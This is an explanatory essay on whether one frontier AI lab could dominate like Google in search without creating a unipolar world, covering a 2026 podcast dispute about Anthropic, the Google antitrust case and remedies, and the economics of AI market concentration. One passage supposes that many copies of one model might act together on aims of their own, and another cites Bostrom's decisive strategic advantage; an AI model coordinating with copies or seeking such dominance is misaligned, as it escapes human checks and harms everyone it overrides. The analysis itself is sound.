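# Can one AI lab become as dominant as Google without creating a unipolar world?

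## What dominance, monopoly and a unipolar world mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Examples include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind division. Businesses now use these models to write software, answer customers and do research, and some would find it hard to stop. This has led people to ask whether one lab could become as dominant in AI as Google is in search, so far ahead that everyone else has to plan around it. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Some people fear a much larger concentration of power, a "unipolar" world in which one actor has power that all the others together cannot check. Google has never had that much power, so a company can dominate a market without it. It is less clear whether a company that sells general-purpose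 intelligence could dominate its market without gaining such power.

### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026, a public argument over how far Anthropic expects to go began on All-In, a technology and business podcast co-hosted by the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar. Gavin Baker, who manages the hedge fund Atreides Management, said that several people he trusted, whom he did not name, had told him of a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Anthropic could one day be "the only private company in the world" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Baker said he would probably not bet on it happening, and Sacks called the idea hubristic.

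Anthropic denied the story at once. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. Baker thanked him for setting the record straight, but then complained that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's communications chief, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei posted two long replies on August 15 and did not mention the remark in either, which Sacks later pointed out. The claim is hearsay with no named witness, and Anthropic denies it, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei thinks. It spread anyway, and the headline of *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese account that reproduces most of the exchange, presents the remark as something Amodei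 said.

In reply to the rumor, Douglas wrote that concentrated economic power was one of the things Anthropic worried about most, and that governments should not let any company have so much influence. He also complained that the same critics say Anthropic has no moat (no lasting advantage over its rivals) and, a sentence later, that it might be the last company left. Both claims can be true if Anthropic gains an advantage later, but anyone who makes both should explain what will change.

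Amodei conceded more, writing that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", which he attributed to the scaling laws rather than to regulation. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) explains that scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as its builders put more resources into it. Amodei thinks open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, reduce this concentration somewhat but shift power toward whoever has the most compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Baker had presented two options, concentrating AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians through regulation or distributing it widely. Amodei called this a false choice because fair institutions can also spread power. He compared them to courts, which may feel elitist but still protect vulnerable people better than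 mob justice does. Sacks disagreed, answering that AI is "too powerful to centralize".

Baker and Amodei agree that AI could concentrate power but disagree about the remedy, and neither specified what kind of power they meant. Even in the rumor as Baker told it, the world's governments would still exist alongside Anthropic. Baker also wrote that some months earlier he had thought nationalization was the main risk to Anthropic. A company that a government can nationalize does not have unchecked power, even if it is enormously rich.

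### Sacks's prediction of a monopoly

Three months before the quarrel, on May 8, Sacks warned in All-In's *Elon's Anthropic Deal, The Next AI Monopoly?* (2026) that Anthropic could become the largest monopoly in history if it kept growing tenfold. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had risen from about $10 billion to $44 billion in four months.

The projection depends on revenue continuing to grow tenfold each year, which would take it from $44 billion to $440 billion after one year and $4.4 trillion after two, around a seventh of the yearly output of the US economy. Growth has already fallen short of that pace. Kahn cited a Bloomberg report in August that put annualized revenue at $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. That is still very fast, but it amounts to roughly fourfold growth a year. Benzinga reported that Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to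 $200 billion by 2028.

Revenue alone is also not enough to show that a company has a monopoly, because it can grow very fast in a market where its rivals are growing too. Whether it has a monopoly depends on what its customers could do if it raised its prices.

### What a frontier lab sells

A lab mostly sells the use of a model, which it has to train and then run. In training, specialized chips adjust the model's parameters, the enormous set of numbers inside it, until the model performs well. The lab pays for training before it has a product, and the cost is the same however many people use the model. Running the finished model to serve users is called inference. Each answer takes some computing, so the cost of inference rises with use.

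Consumers typically pay a monthly subscription for a chat application. Businesses often connect the model to their own software and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. In either case the model's parameters normally stay on computers that the lab controls or rents, so the lab can change the model, raise the price or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the customer can keep a copy, so the developer doesn't have this control. When Anthropic's revenue was about $4 billion a year, Amodei told John Collison on the podcast Cheeky Pint that it came from a wide range of uses. By August 2026, demand for coding tools was driving much of the growth.

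A lab needs compute for both parts of this work, and it may not own any. According to the newsletter *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* (2026), Anthropic rents a data center called Colossus 1 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes a competing model. So a lab can outsell its rivals and still depend on one of them for compute.

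### Four conditions

At least four different things get called "dominance" or "monopoly" in arguments like this one.

A company is *infrastructure* when other people's work stops, or gets much worse, without it. This does not require a large market share. For example, many companies run their operations on Google's cloud computing business and would be in serious trouble if it failed, yet it has a smaller market share than Amazon's or Microsoft's. Several labs could be infrastructure at the same time, each for its own customers.

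*Dominance* means that one firm leads its market by a wide margin and others must plan around it. Netscape was dominant in the mid-1990s, when most people browsed the web with its software. But it could not keep charging for its browser, because Microsoft gave away a rival one and bundled it with Windows. Netscape made its browser free in January 1998 but still lost most of its users.

Netscape lacked *monopoly power*, the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing the market. Microsoft had it in operating systems. Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers of the standard type, so a computer maker that disliked Microsoft's terms had no real alternative. Although Microsoft could dictate terms to its customers, it was still subject to the state. The US government sued, the courts found that Microsoft had maintained its monopoly illegally, and the company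 had to accept limits on how it treated computer makers and rival software.

*Unipolar power* would have let it ignore the ruling. An actor has this power when all the others together cannot check it, including governments, armies and courts as well as competitors. No company has come close, and it is doubtful that any state has. Writers on international relations often call the years after the Cold War unipolar, following the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote of a "unipolar moment" in 1990. They mean that the United States was far stronger than any other country. Russia still had enough nuclear weapons to deter an American attack, so under the stricter definition used here, the United States was dominant but the world was not unipolar.

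An actor does not have to meet these conditions in order. A lab that kept its best model to itself would gain no sales or market share from it, but the model might still give the lab a large advantage in research, finance or cyberattack. Baker said on the podcast that he was sure Anthropic had more advanced models than the ones it sold. If unreleased models matter a great deal, market share is a poor guide to power, and a lab with a small share could still pose a serious danger.

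### Measuring concentration

For markets, economists have a standard measure of how far a few firms dominate, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To compute it, take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The index ranges from near 0, for a market with very many small firms, to 10,000 for a single firm with 100 percent. If one lab has 90 percent of the market and two others have 5 percent each, the index is 8,100 + 25 + 25 = 8,150. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the two small labs add almost nothing. With four equal firms, about the number that Amodei has forecast for the frontier, the index is 4 × 625 = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

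A market split evenly among four AI labs would score 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies classify a market above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". The four-lab market would therefore be an oligopoly, in which each firm is large enough to affect prices, and regulators would closely examine any merger between the labs.

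The index also depends heavily on how the market is defined. The classic case is *United States v. du Pont* (1956). Du Pont made about three quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States, and the government called this a monopoly. The Supreme Court ruled for du Pont because it decided that the relevant market was all flexible packaging, including foil and waxed paper, where cellophane had less than a fifth. Many economists think the court got this wrong, because a monopolist raises its price until customers start to look at substitutes, so the fact that they have substitutes at that price doesn't show that the monopolist lacks market power. The same problem comes up with AI. A lab might have most of the sales of models that can carry out a long programming job alone, a modest share of all AI services, and a tiny share of all the office work that its models could in principle do.

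### Whose poles?

The HHI counts firms, but "unipolar" and "multipolar" can also describe states or AI systems, and the counts can differ.

Suppose four equal labs operate under one government that can order any of them to stop serving a customer or to hand over a model. The market has an HHI of 2,500, but to a foreign country the four labs may still look like a single pole. The Trump administration did something similar in June 2026, when it temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Kahn cited a Financial Times report that the British government was now assessing the effects of losing access to the leading American models. A second American supplier would give little protection against an order that covers both. Conversely, if two hostile countries each had one national AI monopoly, the HHI inside each would be 10,000, but the world would still have two poles.

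Labs and their government can count as one actor to varying degrees, since companies can sue, lobby and refuse contracts. Amodei has said that he is uneasy with private companies building AI. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, reported that he suggested joint governance rather than control by the government alone. Joint governance would add a check if companies and the government could still overrule each other, but would remove one if they came to act together.

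Baker wrote in his reply to Douglas that he wanted as many AIs as possible to exist, to raise the chance that one of them would share his values. He was counting AI systems, and the number of companies is only a rough proxy for that. A million copies of one model have the same parameters and probably many of the same flaws, even if they work for a million different customers. If the copies ever acted on aims of their own, they might act together. One company could also run several models that it had trained quite differently, and these might check one another to some extent.

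The philosopher Nick Bostrom has two terms for the extreme case. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A *singleton*, a term he had introduced earlier, is a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent internal or external threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain.

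A decisive strategic advantage belongs to an actor, while a singleton is a way the world could be organized, and either can exist without the other. An actor with the advantage might decline to use it. The closest historical parallel is probably the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It had few of them at first, so the advantage may not have been decisive, but it did not try to take over the world. States could also form a singleton by agreement, even if none of them had ever been strong enough to force the rest. Bostrom's definition covers a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship or a ruling AI. A treaty body able to enforce its rules on every lab and every army would qualify, even if dozens of AI companies still competed for customers.

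## How Google became dominant and where its power stopped

Google received about 80% of US search queries in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020, when its share on mobile devices was nearly 95%. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, received 6%. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington relied on these numbers in August 2024, when he ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had broken the law to keep its monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) defends that ruling on appeal. Its account of the law is partisan, but it takes these figures from the judge's findings.

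### How the lead sustained itself

Each time someone searches, the search engine records what they typed, which result they clicked, how long they spent on the results page and whether they came back to it. Someone who comes straight back probably did not find what they wanted. From enough of these records, engineers can work out which pages to keep in the index (the engine's stored copy of the web), what people mean when they misspell a word, and how to rank the results. The records also help with rare queries, which a small search engine may never have received.

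Google had far more of this data than anyone else. It trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, and Mehta found that Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect as much. That is about 16 times as long, roughly what one would expect from the two companies' shares of queries.

Better results attract users, and users attract advertisers. Businesses divided their spending on text ads (paid links that look like ordinary search results) roughly according to each search engine's share of queries, so about 90% of it went to Google. Google could also use data on which ads people clicked to choose better ones. Mehta found that Google set prices for text ads without considering competitors' prices, and often raised them by 5% to 15% at a time. Advertisers stayed despite the increases, which is good evidence of monopoly power.

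Google spent much of the money on making itself the default, the preset search engine on a phone or browser. Users rarely change the default, and many don't know that it exists. By 2021 Google was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year for this position, almost four times all its other search costs combined. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. About half of US queries went through defaults covered by these contracts, and another 20% went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves. Those queries brought in more data and revenue, which helped pay for the next round of contracts.

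Google's original license let Apple offer other search engines as well. In 2005 Google, worried that Yahoo might replace it, began to share advertising revenue with Apple in return for exclusivity. Apple asked in 2009 and again in 2012 for the option of choosing a different default without losing its share of the revenue, but Google refused. Makers of Android phones needed Google's Play Store, because an Android phone without it is hard to sell. To license it, they had to put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstall Chrome.

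A rival could not simply outbid Google, because each default was worth more to Google than to anyone else. Suppose a group of phone users makes searches that would earn Google $100 in advertising but would earn a smaller search engine, with fewer advertisers and less data, only $50. If Google hands over 60% of its revenue, the phone maker gets $60. The smaller engine can't match that even by handing over all $50. These numbers are invented, but Mehta concluded that Google could pay more because it made more money from each search.

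Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, raised money, hired engineers, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. But it could not get onto phones and browsers efficiently, and it shut down within four years of launching. Venture capitalists came to treat search as a "no fly zone".

### Did Google win on merit?

Google says it won because it had the better product. It told the appeals court that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, and that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose it because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most advertising revenue. Some evidence supports this. Google already had 80% of queries in 2009. Mozilla made Yahoo the default for American Firefox users in 2014, but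 ended the arrangement after three years and went back to Google.

Still, defaults have a large effect even when the default product is less popular. Bing is the default on Microsoft's Edge browser and had about 80% of searches there, according to Mehta's 2024 opinion. Some Edge users presumably like Bing, but it is hard to believe that most prefer it when so few people elsewhere do.

Mehta found that the contracts "significantly contributed" to Google's dominance, though he did not think they were the only reason for it. This finding matters because US law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it to get or keep one by unfair means. A firm that grows through a superior product, business skill or luck has done nothing illegal. A case like the one against Google would therefore fail against an AI lab that took the whole market just by having the best model.

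### The 2025 remedies

Mehta decided what to do about the violation in September 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He refused to make Google sell Chrome, the government's most drastic request. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, because he feared that ending the payments would badly hurt phone makers and browser companies.

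He did ban exclusive deals. Google may not tie its payments to a commitment of more than a year, stop a partner from offering a rival's product, or require a partner to install Google's search engine to license the Play Store.

The judge also tried to take away some of the advantage Google had already gained. Qualified competitors can get a one-time copy of some of the data in Google's search index and some of its data on how people search. For five years they can also license search results and text ads from Google while they build their own systems. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40% of its queries, and the cap then falls to push competitors toward independence. The judgment lasts six years.

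Generative AI influenced the whole decision. No witness at the 2023 trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did. Mehta wrote that the proceedings had become as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading into AI as about competition in search. The ban on exclusive contracts therefore covers Google Assistant and the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. Google can pay Samsung to preinstall Gemini, for example, but cannot forbid Samsung to preinstall ChatGPT as well. An AI company with a plan to compete in search can also apply for the shared data and the licensed results.

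AI also seems to have made Mehta more lenient. He considered continued payments "more palatable" than in 2024 because AI companies, unlike the older search engines, had enough money to compete for placement. He wrote that looking into the future was "not exactly a judge's forte", and said he was prepared to revisit a payment ban if competition did not recover.

*Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* (Brennan, 2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Google was exceptionally well placed to use its search monopoly to dominate generative AI. The government had at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in rival AI companies, including Anthropic, but Mehta did not even require Google to report new investments of this kind. Brennan's worry is reasonable, since Google can still pay the same phone makers to carry Gemini.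 But it can no longer pay them to refuse competing products, which was the part of the old contracts that did most to shut rivals out.

### Where the appeals stand

Google filed notice of appeal on January 16, 2026, and asked the court to pause the ruling during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals on February 3. When the department filed its final brief on October 21, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument. Both sides had asked for a date as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

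Google argues that general search is not a separate market, because people also look for things on specialized sites such as Expedia. It also maintains that its contracts were ordinary competition, which "never violates the antitrust laws", in the words of a filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The US Department of Justice replies that even a company with the best product and price has no right to use contracts to hinder its rivals.

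The government no longer seeks the sale of Chrome, but it still wants a ban on payments for search placement. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about du Pont's General Motors stock. The government reads that decision as requiring a judge to make sure a remedy will restore competition before considering whom else it might hurt, and it argues that Mehta did this in the wrong order. The states argue that without the ban, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as reported in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

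Google's lawyers are contesting how to carry out the existing order. They have told Mehta's court that the enforcers want measures beyond what the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### What dominance did not bring

Google's payments to Apple show both its strength and the limits of its power. A company with unchecked power would not have to pay another company $20 billion a year. Google had to because Apple controlled access to iPhone users, which Google needed and could not take. Mehta found that the money also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine, so Google was partly paying a possible rival to stay out of the market. Apple could still decide to launch one, which allowed it to charge Google a great deal.

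Google also failed in several markets where its money and enormous number of users should have helped. It opened a social network, Google+, in 2011 and closed it to consumers in 2019. People's friends were already on Facebook, and better search results were no reason to leave them. Stadia, its video game streaming service, lasted just over three years. Google's monopoly was limited even in advertising. Judge Mehta found that it had monopoly power over text ads but not over search advertising as a whole, because Amazon, Walmart and other retailers sell ads alongside searches on their own sites (Bloomberg Law, *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults*).

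Google's dominance did spread beyond search, but mostly to products that it could give away and fund with advertising. Chrome, Android and YouTube all did very well, and Chrome and Android also helped protect its position in search.

Governments also limited Google's power. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Google stopped running its censored search engine in mainland China in 2010, after a dispute with the government over censorship and hacking, and has had almost no share of search there since. In a separate US case about the technology that places ads on websites, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up that technology but declined to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.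 Google is appealing that decision too, and newspaper publishers are pursuing their own suit.

None of this has ended Google's dominance. The US antitrust agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In September 2025, Mehta wrote that no rival had taken market share from Google since the trial. The courts can tell Google how it must behave, which is enough to rule out unipolar power, but they have done much less to restore competition.

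The courts have also been slow. The government sued in October 2020 over a practice that began in 2005, and the appeals court will probably not decide before 2027. Courts can act only on what they can find out, and according to the US Department of Justice, which cites Mehta's findings, Google systematically destroyed employees' internal messages and continued for several years after it was told to preserve evidence.

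### ChatGPT

The most serious challenge to Google came from outside the search business, and Google's own researchers helped make it possible. In 2017 they published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and anyone could build on it. OpenAI, then a small research organization, was among those that did. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google had more money, more data and a far larger audience.

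ChatGPT avoided most of the obstacles that had stopped Neeva. OpenAI could train a language model on text, so it did not need years of click data. ChatGPT also did not need to be anyone's default, because people were curious enough to visit the website or install the app themselves.

OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million in October. Google says search did not shrink over this period. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified in 2025 that US queries had grown by 1.5% to 2% since the company introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its results, in 2024. But Apple's Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in April 2025. Google responded that total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

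It is hard to tell from these numbers how much business Google has lost. Weekly user counts don't measure how many questions people ask, and Google's figures don't include the questions people ask ChatGPT instead. The two products also overlap only partly. Executives from both companies said in court that people use both for factual questions, but use chatbots for things like writing code or making images. I think it would be too strong to say that chatbots were replacing search in 2025. They had probably taken much of the growth in online question-asking, while Google kept most of its existing traffic. In October 2026 the government's lawyers were still describing AI products as a "potential threat" to Google's dominance.

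Google has also adapted, with AI Overviews, a more conversational AI Mode inside search, and Gemini. OpenAI still needs search. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified that the company wants to build a "super assistant" that can help with any task, and that this requires search. OpenAI asked Google to supply search results for ChatGPT, and Google refused. So Google's dominance did not stop a newcomer from building a huge business alongside search, but it gave Google some influence over what the newcomer could do next.

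### What an AI lab would have to reproduce

To hold a position like Google's, a lab would need a product that improves with use in a way that rivals can't copy. Google's search engine improved this way by using data on what people clicked. It is less clear that chatbots improve this way from conversations, because much of a model's ability comes from training that doesn't involve customers. The lab would also have to control the places where people choose an AI system, or pay the companies that do. Apple, Google and Microsoft own many of these places, including the main operating systems for phones and personal computers.

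Paying for placement requires very high profits. Google could afford $26.3 billion a year partly because one more search costs it very little to answer. A lab has to pay for the computing behind every answer, and it may be renting the computers from a competitor. It would also need customers who stay even when another lab's model is slightly better, whether from habit or because switching is expensive.

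A lab that managed all this would be dominant, but whether the world stayed multipolar would depend on limits like those Google ran into. Some of these limits may be weaker for AI. Being good at search helped Google little in social networking, whereas a model that can write software, do research and plan a marketing campaign might help its owner in almost any business. The lab would still have to deal with companies that control something it needs, perhaps chip makers or data center owners, as Google had to deal with Apple. For the world to stay multipolar, foreign governments would also have to be able to refuse the lab's products and manage without them.

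Courts would need to be able to find out what the lab was doing and enforce their orders. They would probably also have to act faster, because the search case has already lasted six years and a lab's revenue can multiply within months. New companies would also need a way to enter the market. OpenAI had one because Google published the transformer. The leading labs now disclose much less about how they build their best models, so the next newcomer may have less to start from.

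## Why frontier models are made by a few firms

A newcomer that knew all the leading labs' secrets would still need an enormous amount of compute. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic analysis of the market for AI models, cites an estimate that Google spent $130 million on compute to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. That covers only the final training run, and labs do many trial runs first. Spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled each year, so a comparable run in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion if the trend held. Few organizations can risk that much on a product that might be worse than its rivals.

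### What it costs to make and run a model

Most of the fixed cost goes into pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge collection of general data. The lab can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular use such as medicine. Each use adds a fixed cost, but a much smaller one, because fine-tuning takes less data and compute.

Only the cost of inference rises with use, so the average cost per customer falls as customers join, an effect economists call *economies of scale*. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and $100 a year to run for each customer. With 10 million customers, the lab spends $500 on each in the first year, and with 100 million it spends $140.

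There are also *economies of scope*, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can edit an essay, plan a holiday and find errors in code. A company that wants to sell only legal software would have to pay for nearly all the same pre-training to build its own model, so renting one usually makes more sense.

Hiring skilled people adds to the cost of entry. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and where other good researchers already are, so Korinek and Vipra expect that a new lab would have to pay them a premium to move.

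AI labs have to pay their fixed cost again unusually soon. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), which analyzes the prospectus Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. A water company can use its pipes for decades, so a challenger has to build a network that the incumbent has already paid for. A lab's old models protect it much less, because it has to train a new one about as often as a challenger does. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three of a popular public ranking within 17 months.

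### When AI would be a natural monopoly

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose every firm must pay a fixed cost F, plus a constant cost c for each unit it makes. One firm can then supply a quantity Q for F + cQ, while two firms would spend 2F + cQ to supply the same quantity.

By this definition, any standardized product with a fixed cost and a constant unit cost is a natural monopoly, even if the fixed cost is tiny. A more useful test is whether a second firm could earn enough to cover its own fixed cost. A second AI lab would fail this test if training cost so much relative to what customers will pay that two labs could not both recover it. One lab's model would also have to suit nearly everyone, because otherwise a second lab could cover its costs by serving the customers who preferred its model. And the second lab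 would have to lack a much cheaper way to get a comparable model, such as copying the leader's.

The unit cost of serving customers would also have to stay flat or fall as a lab grew. Anthropic's seems to have risen in the summer of 2026. The company had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, and this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic could fix this by signing more long contracts, so the higher cost limits how fast a lab can take over a market more than how large it can become.

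### Korinek and Vipra on price wars and tipping

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. The best models were also what economists would call close substitutes. In head-to-head comparisons judged by users, OpenAI's best model was expected to beat Google's only 55.3% of the time and Anthropic's 57.7%.

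Prices fell quickly too. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra describe this as close to *Bertrand competition*, in which firms sell identical products and each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the others. The firms undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

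This is good for customers, but at that price no firm earns back the cost of training. Fierce price competition is therefore weak evidence that a market will keep many firms. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few firms with large profits. Investors tolerated the losses because each hoped to back a survivor.

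Whether AI also *tips*, or collapses toward a single firm, depends on how strongly the forces that tipped those markets apply to it. Economies of scale and scope are at least as strong for AI as for the platforms. *Network effects*, which make a product more useful to each person as others join, are much weaker, because ChatGPT doesn't get noticeably better for one user when another signs up. User data also matters less than it did for Google. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even help the firm that is behind, if each additional batch is worth much less than the last. But they think habit keeps people from switching, as it did with the platforms.

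A lab with better models can also use them to build the next ones faster, an advantage that platforms like Google did not have. If this effect is strong and research doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could move further ahead with every generation.

Without such a runaway lead, the outcome depends mostly on whether training costs or demand grows faster. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs reduce the number of labs that a market of a given size can support, "creating a growing force towards natural monopoly". But better models also attract more spending, and they say it is unclear whether that spending will keep pace with costs. In their abstract, they describe a "tendency towards greater market concentration", which is a weaker claim than predicting a monopoly. *Economic Policy* published the paper in 2025, but most of its evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, when the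 whole market was tiny by today's standards.

### Amodei's comparison with cloud computing

Amodei expects a few AI firms to survive. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that monopolies such as Facebook ordinarily come from network effects, while very high costs of entry produce industries with a small number of firms. His example was cloud computing, the business of renting out computers in large data centers, which has "three, maybe four" major firms, the same number he expects in AI.

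An investor with $100 billion who wanted to enter the cloud business would also have to match skills that the incumbents have built up over many years. If the new company succeeded, it would add to the supply and lower everyone's profit margins, including its own. Most investors will therefore stay out, and the existing firms can go on earning moderate profits. Amodei thinks AI labs should do somewhat better than cloud companies because their products differ more. For example, some models are better at certain kinds of coding, and models also differ in style.

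He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and joked that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly". His argument is also incomplete, because high entry costs explain why newcomers stay out but could just as well leave one incumbent as three. The comparison with cloud computing may even overestimate how many firms can survive, since a cloud company can add data centers as customers arrive, while a lab has to pay for an entire training run before it has anything to sell. However, differences between models could let more labs survive than the cost of training alone would suggest.

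Patel objected that the three leading labs were not making a profit. Amodei answered with invented round numbers. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the following year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so its accounts show a loss of $7 billion even though each model makes money.

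His other example describes a lab after this rapid growth has leveled off. The lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, which leaves $50 billion of profit. Amodei said that labs would split their compute because each further dollar of training improves the model by less, while a lab that spent only on inference would soon have outdated models. Profits swing so much because a lab must order its compute before it knows the demand. If it orders too little, customers use most of the compute, so profits are high but little is left for research. If it orders too much, it has plenty for research but loses money.

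Patel asked Amodei whether this state could last. He argued that a lab can charge high prices only while its model is better than the alternatives, so it would have to keep improving forever. He also thought that advances in AI research spread unusually fast, which would make a lead hard to keep. Amodei rejected the idea that the profits required constant progress, but he said that if AI models became able to produce new models by themselves, that ability could spread through the economy until "anyone can build anything" and no company had a lasting advantage. He placed this far in the future and was not sure what would happen then.

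Korinek and Vipra start from the same possibility, AI that builds AI, and worry that it would produce a large monopoly. The result depends on who gets to use such a system, and how soon. A lab that builds one and keeps it private gets a head start, but if everyone can rent or copy it, the skill barrier mostly disappears. Even then, anyone asking an AI to build a frontier model would have to pay for the compute, so Amodei's leveling would also require training to become affordable to a great many organizations.

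### How many labs can a market pay for?

Amodei mentioned the *Cournot equilibrium*, a standard economic model of a market with a few firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given, and their total output determines the price. The model can show both how Amodei could be right and how the same market could end up with one firm.

Suppose the price of a unit of AI service is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total that all the firms sell, and each unit costs 20 to supply. A firm that sells q units while its rivals together sell R earns (80 − q − R) × q. If it sells more, it earns something on the extra units but lowers the price of all the others. Its profit is highest at q = (80 − R)/2. When there are n identical firms, R is (n − 1) × q, and solving for q gives

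$$q = \frac{80}{n+1}, \qquad P = 20 + \frac{80}{n+1}, \qquad \text{profit per firm} = \left(\frac{80}{n+1}\right)^2$$

The profit here leaves out the fixed cost of training. The table subtracts two possible values of it.

| Firms | Price | Profit per firm before fixed cost | After a fixed cost of 300 | After a fixed cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 600 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 711 | 411 | −289 |
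| 3 | 40 | 400 | 100 | −600 |
| 4 | 36 | 256 | −44 | −744 |

With a fixed cost of 300, three firms can make money, but a fourth would make all four lose money, so it stays out. This is the outcome Amodei forecasts. With a fixed cost of 1,000, even two firms can't both cover their costs, so the market is a natural monopoly in the practical sense. Customers, the unit cost and the way firms compete are the same in both cases.

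Demand matters as much as cost. If the number of customers doubles and they want the same things as before, each firm sells twice as much at the same price and earns twice the profit. A tenfold rise in training costs, from 300 to 3,000, therefore still leaves room for three firms if demand also grows tenfold. If training costs instead triple to 900, in line with the yearly trend, demand has to grow at least 2.25-fold to keep three firms in business. If demand grows less than about 1.27-fold, only one firm can survive.

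Recent demand has easily passed that test. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, though some of the increase may have come from customers who switched from competitors. Growth this fast can't continue for long. Amodei told Patel that AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, but compute roughly triples each year. At some point training budgets will have to grow more slowly too, or some labs will have to stop making frontier models.

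The example treats the fixed cost as given, but labs choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms compete by spending on quality, a bigger market often leads to bigger budgets instead of more firms. A larger market gives each lab more reason to pay for a better model, and its rivals have to keep up. If AI works like this, growing demand could support three or four labs without ever supporting ten.

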